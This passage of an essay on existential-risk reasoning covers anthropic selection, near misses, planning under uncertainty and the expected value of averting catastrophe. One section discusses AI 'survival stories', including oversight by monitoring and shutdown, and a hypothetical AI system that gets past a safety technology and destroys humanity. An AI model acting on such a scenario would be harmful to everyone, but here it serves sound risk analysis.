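The fossil record of other species provides a check, because people would probably be here to study it whether or not a particular kind of mammal had survived. High estimates of the natural extinction rate for mammals are about 1 in 560,000 per species per year, well below the limit of 1 in 87,000. Mass extinctions are also rare, with about 18 in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Ćirković and colleagues cite a theory that the Toba eruption reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But our survival looks less like a lucky escape given two facts that Snyder-Beattie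 and colleagues point out: most great apes show no population crash at the time, and human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the date of Earth's formation to set a limit, undistorted by selection, on how often planet-destroying disasters happen. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could prevent their formation. Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that the disasters are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas calculates that just counting the years of survival would give 4.5 billion years, so here too correcting for selection changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

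None of these records includes a species that built nuclear weapons or engineered a virus. The upper limits on the rate of natural extinction apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. For technological dangers, near misses are the closest substitute for such a record, because people survive them and can count them.

Suppose that one serious crisis in ten ends in catastrophe in both cases. A hazard rate of 1 per cent then implies a crisis in 10 per cent of years, and a rate of 0.01 per cent implies a crisis in 0.1 per cent of years. The table shows the probability of the safer case after eighty years, starting from even odds.

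| Crises survived | If survival counts as evidence | If the shadow cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| 1 | 97% | 94% |
| 2 | 26% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The number of crises matters far more here than the dispute about the anthropic shadow, but it is hard to know how close each crisis came to catastrophe. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a list of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought such a war was never likely. If Waltz and Mueller are right, the safeguards worked in these crises, and a long list of crises is compatible with a low hazard rate.

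Even a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one in a thousand would. If Kennedy's odds of war were right, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for all natural causes combined.

Smaller disasters leave people alive to count them, so forecasters can use their frequency to estimate that of larger ones. Ćirković and colleagues discuss doing this with asteroid craters, but warn that it is unclear where the extrapolation should start and that long-run averages hide changes over time. The second problem is worse for technological disasters, whose causes can change within a decade.

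### New kinds of technology

Eighty years without catastrophe is direct evidence only about the technologies that existed during those years. Bostrom's urn of inventions illustrates how much we could infer from it about later ones. Suppose that people have drawn 100 balls, none of them black, and that they began by treating every possible share of black balls, from zero to 100 per cent, as equally likely. The chance that the next ball is black is then 1 in 102, and the chance that none of the next 100 is black is about 50 per cent.

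This calculation assumes that future balls come from the same mixture as past ones. Bostrom doubts that the urn is so well mixed. He pictures it as a long tube, because some inventions depend on earlier ones and no society uses both jet planes and flint axes. If the balls further down differ from those at the top, we can infer little about them from an early run of white ones.

The forecaster can allow for this by estimating the chance that new technologies have the same hazard rate as those of the past eighty years. If they don't, the forecaster goes back to even odds between a hazard rate of 1 per cent and one of 0.01 per cent.

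| Chance of continuity | Probability of the safer case | Chance of surviving the next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 62% |
| 50% | 59% | 54% |
| 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 45% |

Someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow argument gets the bottom row whatever the chance of continuity.

Continuity is most plausible when a new technology repeats something that has already happened many times. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees considered whether particle accelerators might trigger a process that destroys the Earth. They argued that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without triggering one. Ćirković and colleagues reject this use of the record because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. If Thomas is right, the record does count, and it bears directly on accelerators because they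 produce the same kind of collision.

Evolution's failure to produce a virus that could kill everyone does not show that people couldn't engineer one. Nielsen explains that molecules can be arranged in so many ways that chance has tried only a minute fraction of them in billions of years, whereas a designer who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones.

Experience with an older technology can make people overconfident. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the US military's chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, who predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. He had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But the bomb depended on nuclear reactions, and he could learn very little about those from experience with chemical explosives.

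If humanity survived the past eighty years because governments recognise threats and restrain themselves, those habits may still help with the next technology. Bostrom gives them little credit and writes that "we have just been lucky". Part of the luck was that nuclear bombs need scarce materials, which governments can control. Making a pathogen requires no comparably scarce material, so much of what kept nuclear weapons out of private hands would not carry over to biology.

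## Should one plan only for the cases in which survival is possible?

A patient has one of two diseases. The first is 90 per cent likely and always fatal. The second is 10 per cent likely, and a cheap, harmless drug cures it. The doctor should prescribe the drug, because it saves the patient in the second case and makes no difference in the first.

A similar argument applies to human survival. People's choices may greatly affect whether they survive if defence can win, but not if offence has a lasting advantage that makes the end of civilisation certain. They should therefore act as if defence can work, even if it probably can't. Aschenbrenner reasoned partly this way when he set aside the range of his growth model in which catastrophe is certain.

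Planning for a case is not evidence that it holds, as with the vaccine factories in the first section. The argument also works only if the drug neither helps nor harms someone with the first disease. If it slowed that disease, or made the patient's last months miserable, the doctor would have to consider both diseases.

### When a case can be ignored

The expected gain from a policy is a sum over the possible cases:

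expected gain = Σ (probability of the case × leverage in that case × value of surviving in that case)

Leverage, the change in the chance of survival, is negative if the policy makes survival less likely.

A case adds nothing to the sum if its probability, the value of survival in it, or the policy's leverage there is zero. A possible case in which survival has value can be ignored when choosing between policies only if they all have the same leverage there, because it then adds the same amount to every total. This is true of a hopeless world and of one in which survival is guaranteed. It may not be true of a world with a 1 per cent chance of survival, since one of the policies might raise that chance to 11 per cent.

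The formula counts only survival, but even in a doomed world it matters how long civilisation lasts, and a lower hazard rate makes it last longer on average. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this point about AI, writing that people should try to delay the end even if every route to survival fails.

### A choice between two policies

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the world is offence-dominant. It has the resources to speed up defences or to restrict access to dangerous technology, but not both. Speeding up defences helps only if defence can win. Restricting access helps a lot if offence dominates, but does slight harm if it doesn't, because it also hinders the people who develop defences. For simplicity, the example assumes that the government values survival equally in both cases, although survival may be worth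 less where more dangers would follow.

| Policy | Survival if offence-dominant (70% likely) | Survival if defence-dominant (30% likely) | Mixed estimate | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 60% | 18.7% | – |
| Speed up defences | 1% | 80% | 24.7% | 6.0 points |
| Restrict access | 11% | 58% | 25.1% | 6.4 points |

A planner who considers only the defence-dominant case will speed up defences, which gains 20 points there, while restricting access loses 2. But restricting access is better when both cases are weighted by probability. It gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 points, while speeding up defences gains 0.3 × 20 = 6.0 points.

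The result would reverse if restricting access raised survival in the offence-dominant case to 10 per cent instead of 11. The expected gain from restricting access would then fall to 5.7 points, and speeding up defences would be better. No government could estimate these figures to within a percentage point, but it would lose little by choosing wrongly when the two totals are so close. Ignoring the offence-dominant case is a more serious mistake when that case is very likely, as the next table shows.

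| Probability that offence dominates | Gain from speeding up defences | Gain from restricting access |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 60% | 8.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 70% | 6.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 90% | 2.0 points | 8.8 points |

The better policy changes at a probability of about 69 per cent. A planner who always assumes that defence can work will choose to speed up defences in every row, which at 90 per cent is 6.8 points worse than the better policy.

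The government can also work out when it would be safe to ignore the offence-dominant case. Speeding up defences is 22 points better than restricting access in the defence-dominant case, or 6.6 points after weighting by 30 per cent. To make up for this, restricting access has to be at least 9.4 points better in the offence-dominant case. If the analysts were confident that the difference was only 2 or 3 points, ignoring that case would not change the decision.

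Learning which case holds could be worth more than either policy. A government that knew would restrict access in the offence-dominant case and speed up defences in the other, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 13 points. That is 6.6 points more than the best choice it can make without knowing. Planners who have decided to assume that defence can work have no reason to fund research into which case holds.

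### "Unlikely to survive" and "cannot be helped"

The argument for ignoring the offence-dominant case depends on the claim that nothing can be done there. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes that claim from the claim that success is unlikely. It describes a campaigner who thinks a bill has a 50 per cent chance of passing the city council. In one version, the councillors are undecided and will listen to arguments. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. Lobbying the councillors is much more likely to change the result in the first version, even though the campaigner's estimate is the same in both.

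Forethought models this with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they are to begin with. If the chance of success is p, a small effort then raises it by about

α × p × (1 − p)

where α measures how strongly effort affects the odds. The gain is largest when p is 50 per cent and shrinks towards zero at either extreme. For someone unsure of p, the expected gain is α × (m × (1 − m) − v), where m is the average of the possible values of p and v is their variance. Uncertainty about how hard a problem is therefore always lowers the expected benefit of working on it in this model.

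A 10 per cent chance of success might mean that events could go either way, with the odds against success. It might also mean, as Forethought points out, that failure is about 90 per cent likely to be inevitable and that success is otherwise almost guaranteed. The expected gain is 0.09α if p, the chance of success, is certainly 10 per cent, but zero if p is either 0 or 100 per cent.

This model partly supports the argument that the government should act as if defence can work. A policy that doubled the odds of survival would raise the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent in the offence-dominant case and from 60 to 75 per cent in the other case. Although the offence-dominant case is 70 per cent likely, it provides only 13 per cent of the total probability-weighted gain. Restricting access looked better in the earlier example because it multiplied the odds of survival in the offence-dominant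 case by about 12. The assumption that α is the same at every level of risk rules out such an effect, and Forethought says that the formula fails if α depends on p.

Hazard rates give a reason to doubt that assumption. In Sotos's model, halving the number of people able to end civilisation halves the yearly hazard when individual attacks are unlikely, so the chance of surviving any period rises to the square root of its old value. Over a century, the government's 1 per cent chance would rise to 10 per cent and its 60 per cent chance to 77 per cent. After weighting, the offence-dominant case accounts for more than half of the total gain.

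The answer also depends on how far ahead one is planning. If the same hazards continued for ten centuries, halving them would raise the chance of survival in the offence-dominant case from 1 in 10^20 to 1 in 10 billion, which is still practically zero. In the defence-dominant case, the chance would rise from 0.6 to 7.8 per cent. A planner concerned with this century should therefore take the offence-dominant case seriously. One concerned only with the distant future can nearly ignore it, unless a policy could eventually bring the hazard close to zero.

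Forethought's estimates suggest that even wide uncertainty about a problem's difficulty has a limited effect on the expected benefit of working on it. The essay is mainly about "flourishing", which means achieving a mostly great future if humanity survives. Allowing for uncertainty about whether flourishing is already almost settled lowers the expected benefit of working on it by about 60 per cent. The reduction for survival is smaller, partly because nuclear near misses are evidence that survival was never guaranteed. These figures are best guesses, but they show that a problem can be far from hopeless even when its outcome looks almost predetermined.

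### Several convenient assumptions

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI would very probably destroy humanity. He urged people to keep trying to improve the odds, and called this "dying with dignity". Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the strategy but found the phrase depressing, and proposed "play to your outs" instead, from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come up.

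Planning only for the cases in which survival is possible is close to the advice to act as if defence can work, and it carries a risk that Yudkowsky had warned about. One reader of Ladish's essay said that people assume they live in a world where their plan might work, and that after doing this a couple of times they are living in a fantasy. The reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that one can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea.

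A numerical example illustrates the danger. A planner assumes first that defence can win in biology, then that governments will cooperate, and then that AI will remain under control. Each assumption independently has a 30 per cent chance of being true. The planner's policy raises the chance of survival by 20 points if all the assumptions made so far are true, and does nothing otherwise. The last column shows how many points an alternative policy would have to add, on average, in the worlds the planner has ignored to be equally good overall.

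| Assumptions made | Chance that all are true | Expected gain | Gain needed in the ignored worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6.0 points | 8.6 points |
| 2 | 9% | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.54 points | 0.55 points |

If the planner makes only one assumption, an alternative plan has to be quite effective to compete. If the planner makes three, the alternative needs to raise the chance of survival by only about half a percentage point in the worlds the planner has dismissed. Each assumption may have seemed reasonable because little could be done if it were false, but even a small improvement matters when the ignored worlds make up 97 per cent of the probability. The problem is smaller if the assumptions tend to be true together.

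Ladish had anticipated the objection and distinguished comfortable but improbable assumptions from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires several efforts to succeed, it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. Forethought reaches the same conclusion from its formula, in which several factors are multiplied together, and advises people working on one factor to be optimistic about the others.

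Suppose humanity will survive only if it both contains engineered pathogens and keeps AI under control, and the chance of keeping AI under control is 30 per cent. One biosecurity programme raises the chance of containing pathogens by 10 percentage points if AI is under control and has no effect otherwise. A second raises it by 4 points if AI is under control and by 20 if it isn't. The second raises the chance of containment by far more on average (15.2 points against 3), but most of that benefit comes in worlds where AI destroys humanity anyway. The first raises the chance of survival by 3 points and the second by only 1.2. In this example, the planner can ignore the worlds in which AI is out of control, because neither programme can save anyone there.

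Readers of Ladish's essay objected that the comparison with Magic is misleading because a player can know every card left in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who stakes everything on one of them may therefore ruin others without noticing. Ladish accepts that finding real outs is hard and says people may have to spend most of their time looking for them.

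One reader pointed out that things may be less bad than the planner thinks, in which case desperate measures will usually do worse than ordinary good ones. Imagine a planner who is 90 per cent sure that survival is impossible without some drastic action, which would raise the chance to 2 per cent. If the planner is wrong, humanity has an 80 per cent chance without the drastic action and 40 per cent with it. Weighted by probability, the action gains 1.8 points (0.9 × 2) in the first case and loses 4 points (0.1 × 40) in the second, so it lowers the overall chance of survival by 2.2 points even though the planner is probably right about the danger.

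Another reader doubted that the advice would work for large groups. If a hundred people each choose their own favourable case, they may undermine each other's work. In the earlier example, officials who assume that biology is defence-dominant might publish research to help vaccine-makers while colleagues who assume the opposite try to keep it secret.

### What else would be true if humanity survived

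Assuming that humanity survives is different from assuming that defence can work, and it can change a planner's other expectations much more. If survival is likely, most futures in which humanity survives resemble what people already expect, but if it is unlikely, many of them include an unusual event that explains why humanity survived.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that governments will carry on much as they do now, in which case humanity has a 2 per cent chance of survival. The planner also sees a 3 per cent chance that a frightening accident leads to a strict worldwide treaty, which would raise the chance of survival to 50 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance that an economic collapse halts dangerous research, which would raise it to 40 per cent. On these estimates, humanity's overall chance of survival is 4.2 per cent. If humanity survives, there is a 55 per cent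 chance that the treaty or the collapse happened, although together they had only a 5 per cent chance of happening.

Ordinary forecasts are a poor guide to the futures in which humanity survives. A vaccine programme designed for today's regulators and suppliers might become unnecessary under a treaty and impossible to run after a collapse. These futures also differ widely, so a policy that helps in one may do harm in another. Planning only for them would therefore require detailed knowledge of events that nobody expects.

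This objection is much weaker when survival depends on one isolated fact. If humanity survives because cheap air filters can stop every dangerous pathogen, the world might otherwise look much like today's. Assuming that defence has the advantage in biology may therefore leave most other forecasts unchanged, whereas assuming that all governments will cooperate probably won't.

There is another reason not to plan only for the worlds in which people survive. Suppose humanity has a 99 per cent chance of survival in a safe world, 40 per cent in a middling one and 1 per cent in a dangerous one. The safe and middling worlds are each 20 per cent likely, and the dangerous one is 60 per cent likely. A policy raises the chance of survival to 50 per cent in the middling world and has no effect in the others. All of the policy's benefit comes from the middling world, even though the safe world accounts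 for about 70 per cent of the total chance of survival. A planner who imagined a typical future in which people survive would therefore picture the safe world, where the policy isn't needed.

### Survival stories for AI

Cappelen and colleagues compare several ways in which humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, rather than assuming that one favourable case holds. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first premise is false in two of their "survival stories" and the second is false in two others, and each story suggests a different response.

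| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Concentrate on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into more powerful AI | Use any accidents that happen to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Improve methods of shaping AI goals, and treat AI systems as partners |
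| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Invest in monitoring and ways of shutting systems down |

The most likely explanation for humanity's survival need not guide policy. For example, someone might think humanity would most probably survive because of a technical plateau, but in that case survival requires hardly any effort.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the previous ones have failed. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. It rises to about 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance, and falls to 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. They think the most optimistic figures are unjustified and that the risk is at least 5 per cent.

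The four stories may not cover every possibility. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's suggestion of a fifth, in which many powerful AI systems exist and those with acceptable goals restrain the rest. They also agree that leaving out stories makes their estimate an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it is much too high. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the risk is higher than it first appears because of how the layers of protection depend on each other. The estimate also depends on the starting point. Giving each of the four layers an even chance of failing produces a 6.25 per cent risk, while treating the five possible endings (four kinds of survival, and destruction) as equally likely produces 20 per cent.

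Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, observes that this method involves assuming destruction and then asking what could prevent it. That suits problems where any one layer of protection is enough. Better oversight of AI saves humanity only if the other layers fail, so someone working on oversight should plan for worlds in which they do. In the biosecurity example, humanity had to succeed in both domains, so someone working on one should assume success in the other. Whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about other people's work therefore depends on whether survival needs all the safeguards or only one.

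In one of Cappelen and colleagues' examples, any one of four safety layers is enough for humanity to survive. An "alignment fan" gives the technical plateau a 10 per cent chance, the cultural plateau 20 per cent, alignment 50 per cent and oversight 40 per cent, each assuming that the earlier layers fail. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. Raising the chance of oversight from 40 to 50 per cent would lower this by 3.6 points, while raising the chance of alignment from 50 to 60 per cent would lower it by 4.3. An extra 10 points reduces the risk most in the layer that is already most reliable, though it may also be harder to achieve there.

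These calculations assume that improving one layer doesn't weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which it does. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Without the technology, the loss of the city might have led to a ban.

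For the alignment fan, the gain from better oversight would disappear if that oversight lowered the chance of a ban from 20 to 4 per cent. A planner who considered only the oversight story would miss this effect. Cappelen and colleagues think that someone who takes the cultural plateau seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to requiring a licence before release. They do not conclude that people should stop preventing accidents, since prevention also saves lives directly and may barely affect the chance of a ban. To choose between strategies, they suggest estimating the probability of destruction given each one, as the full sum requires.

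Vredenburgh doubts that relying on accidents can be both effective and moral. A regulator who leaves safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will lead to a ban uses the victims as a means to protect others. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they favour responding effectively to accidents that happen anyway, not causing them. But their preference for liability over licensing could still make accidents more likely, so the moral objection applies to at least part of their advice.

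Vredenburgh also warns that waiting for an accident may not work against dangers that build gradually. Before a financial crisis, banks can become more fragile for years while the system still appears to work, and no early failure is alarming enough to bring stricter rules. Widespread dependence on AI might weaken societies in the same way. She recommends monitoring the resilience of the whole system, as central banks do when they test how banks would cope with sudden shocks.

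Gradual dangers also make it easy to mistake a small influence for no influence. Suppose a thousand separate decisions to deploy AI each carry a 0.05 per cent chance of ending civilisation. An official looking at any one of them could reasonably say it makes almost no difference, but the chance of surviving all thousand is only about 61 per cent.

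## Is averting one catastrophe worth less if more will follow?

Suppose the security services stop a group from releasing a pathogen that would have killed everyone. They have saved humanity, but they have also learned that somebody could make such a pathogen and wanted to use it. Both facts make another attempt more likely. The value of stopping the attack depends on how long humanity can expect to survive afterwards, which may be much less time than people had expected before the attempt.

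### What a rescue reveals

Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, argues that the average value of the future is the wrong measure of what we save by averting a catastrophe. Doing so matters only in worlds that faced a fatal danger, and some possible worlds contain more such dangers than others.

Trammell's example is about human psychology. Violence may keep declining, as the psychologist Steven Pinker argues, until people live in peace for good. Or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep producing torture and world wars. If the future would be worse than extinction in the second case, the risk of a final war acts like a fuse, because such a war would cut that future short.

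An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the value of a rescue. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that people can become peaceful, with a future worth 100 units, and a 40 per cent chance that they can't, with a future worth −50. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so deflecting one saves a future worth 40 units on average. But suppose a war that kills everyone has a 1 per cent chance of happening if people can become peaceful and a 20 per cent chance if they can't. A world on the brink of such a war is then 93 per cent likely to be one where people can't become peaceful, and saving it is worth about −40 units on average.

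Someone who accepted these numbers would pay for asteroid defence but oppose groups that work to prevent nuclear war. Even if both futures are better than extinction, preventing the war is worth less than deflecting the asteroid as long as the future after the averted war is the worse of the two.

One reader objected to the example because nuclear war could start by accident, which would reveal little about how violent people are. Trammell agreed that preventing an accidental war might differ little from deflecting an asteroid. Another reader doubted that human nature is so fixed, arguing that people behave differently in different situations, so one leader's decision to start a war is weak evidence about everyone else.

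These objections are weaker when the question is whether technology favours attackers, because the facts about biology that make one fatal pathogen easy to produce probably make the next one easy too. One reader argued that if a programme against bioterrorism prevents extinction, there must be people who want to cause extinction and are able to, so it may be better to look for protection against such people whatever technology they use.

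How a catastrophe is averted also matters. Trammell notes that efforts to make people more cooperative reduce the risk of war only if they work, so the worlds they save tend to be good ones. Similarly, news that air filters contained a pathogen is better than news that the police happened to catch the plotters, because the filters may also stop the next pathogen.

### One century, whatever the risk

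Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, calculated the value of averting one catastrophe when the risk of extinction persists. He used a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that every century carries the same chance of extinction, r, and that nothing of value follows extinction.

Let V be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. So

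V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.2 per cent it is worth 499.

Suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they are. The value of the future rises from (1 − r)(v + V) to v + V, so the gain is r(v + V). Since v + V equals v/r, the gain is exactly v, the value of one century of human life, however large the risk was. A higher risk makes it more likely that removing it prevents a catastrophe, but it shortens the expected time that follows by the same factor.

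Removing a fraction f of the risk is worth fv, so halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth the same as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. Removing a given number of percentage points is worth more when the risk is lower. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005 of a century when it is 20 per cent.

Thorstad challenges a pair of beliefs that many people hold together: that existential risk this century is high, at around 20 per cent, and that reducing it has astronomical value. In this model, the first belief does not support the second, though people usually assume it does. A gain of one century is enormous by ordinary standards, but it is not astronomical.

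Trammell's point explains why the result still holds when nobody knows the risk. Suppose a planner thinks the world is equally likely to be offence-dominant, with a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, or defence-dominant, with a constant risk of 0.2 per cent. If this century were guaranteed to be safe, humanity would last an average of 5 centuries in the first case, counting this one, and 500 in the second. The planner would therefore expect humanity to last 252.5 centuries, the average of the two.

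But suppose a fatal threat appears and somebody averts it. Such a threat is a hundred times more likely in the offence-dominant world, so the planner should now be 99 per cent sure of living there. The expected length falls from 252.5 centuries to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 500, or about 9.9 centuries. Beforehand, the chance of a fatal threat this century is 10.1 per cent, the average of 20 and 0.2. Multiplying 10.1 per cent by 9.9 centuries gives one century, as in Thorstad's model. Using 252.5 centuries instead would give 25.5 centuries, which is about 25 times too much.

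An asteroid strike is equally likely in both worlds, so deflecting an asteroid that would have killed everyone saves about 252.5 centuries on average, compared with 9.9 centuries for stopping a pathogen that would have done the same.

Eliminating this century's risk gains humanity one century in expectation, even if the constant risk is extremely uncertain. A reader of a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, supposed that r, the risk per century, is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 100 per cent. The chance of survival then falls so slowly that the expected lifetime is infinite, as in Ord's calculation with an unknown hazard rate. But there is a 50 per cent chance of a fatal threat this century, and anyone who sees one should expect r to be high. After averting it, humanity can expect to last only two more centuries, so the expected gain is half of that, or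 one century.

The result changes if later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because more people are alive or their lives are better. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of this century's value.

| Value of the Nth century | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today's | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
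| N times today's | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| N² times today's | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

If later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, averting a catastrophe is worth more. The increase is largest where the risk is low, because only a long-lived civilisation reaches the most valuable centuries. If value grows in proportion to N, the same cut in risk is worth about 25 centuries to the planner who assigns equal odds to the two worlds, and nearly all of that comes from the defence-dominant world.

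### If the attackers' advantage is temporary

So far the risk has stayed the same for ever. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, it is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries at a risk of r, and that reaching safety is worth V_safe. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

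fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe

The first term, the benefit during the perilous period, can never exceed one century. The second term, the benefit afterwards, is the chance that this century's threat would have been fatal, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

Suppose attackers have an advantage that causes an existential risk of 20 per cent a century, and the risk drops to 0.2 per cent a century when that advantage ends. The table shows the value of removing all of this century's risk.

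| How long the attackers' advantage lasts | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| This century only | 100 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 80 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 42 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 14 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 2.4 centuries |
| For ever | 1 century |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, spending heavily on survival makes sense, since the person already has a 64 per cent chance of getting through and may then live a long life. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

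How low the risk eventually falls also matters when the perilous period is short. With two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the later risk is 0.1 per cent a century, and 160 if it is 0.01 per cent. With fifty perilous centuries, the same cut is worth 0.1 of a century in both cases.

A fatal threat is evidence that the risk is high now, but it does not show whether the risk will stay high. Suppose a planner is sure of a 20 per cent risk this century and thinks the attackers' advantage is equally likely to last for ever or end with the century. A fatal threat is equally likely in both cases, so averting one does not change those odds. Removing this century's risk is worth 1 century if the advantage lasts and 100 if it ends, for an average of 50.5. Even if the planner puts the chance that the advantage is temporary at only 10 per cent, removing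 the risk is worth 10.9 centuries.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the argument. The published paper makes the slightly milder claim that the hypothesis is poorly supported. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful new technologies. Later inventions will presumably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

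Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser as well as more powerful. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to a child who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains how gaining wisdom would greatly reduce the risk. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people might ignore 95 per cent of the harm from extinction because it would fall on people elsewhere. Uniting the world would make the harm count for twenty times as much in that country's decisions, but Thorstad thinks pessimists need a change orders of magnitude larger. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

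The calculation about unity is less damaging than it looks because it measures how much governments would care about extinction, not how far the risk would fall. A united world would have no rival states racing to build weapons, which could eliminate one source of danger.

Thorstad regards Aschenbrenner's growth model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the risk of bioterrorism grows with the ability to make and modify organisms. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model largely avoids this objection because its hazard rate depends on technology. Both models still depend on governments spending enough on safety, and Thorstad adds that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send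 them towards it, which is why Ord thinks developing one would be a mistake.

Thorstad also doubts that space settlement would reduce the risk soon enough. He leaves aside the idea that advanced AI could end the time of perils, although many pessimists rely on it. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) lists 18 assumptions that a strong version of this idea may need. Two of them depend on the offence–defence balance in biology. Attackers must not gain an advantage large enough to make extinction likely before someone builds a powerful AI system that is reliably on humanity's side. After that, either defences must keep up with new pathogens or the AI must stop people from using them, which could take more surveillance than the public would accept.

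If all 18 assumptions are necessary and independent, and each has a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they all hold is 0.56 per cent. Bernard offers this only as an illustration and warns that the assumptions are probably correlated and that some may not be necessary. Most of them concern how dangerous AI is now, whether the future would be good, and ethics. Only five are about AI lowering existential risk and keeping it low, and five independent assumptions at 75 per cent each have a 24 per cent chance of all being true. In the example above, a 24 per cent chance that the danger ends with this century would make removing this century's risk worth about 25 centuries.

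### Twenty versions of the future

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for Rethink Priorities, extends Thorstad's work. Its model uses years instead of centuries and lets the risk and value of each year change over time. It also includes persistence, which is how long a safety measure keeps working.

In one example, the risk is about 0.22 per cent a year for a century, which adds up to 20 per cent, and then 0.01 per cent a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Without any new safety measures, humanity can expect about 5,117 more years. A policy that halves the risk for the first five years makes humanity about 0.56 per cent more likely to survive them, which adds 0.56 per cent, or 28.6 years, to the expected total.

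Muñoz Morán then combined four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth in value. The table shows most of the results for a much smaller intervention, which reduces the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it is today.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
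| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| One perilous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 |

If value stays constant, the measure is worth a little over four hours when the risk never changes, and about three days when there is one perilous period. If value grows cubically, the measure's worth differs by a factor of about 160,000 between those two patterns of risk.

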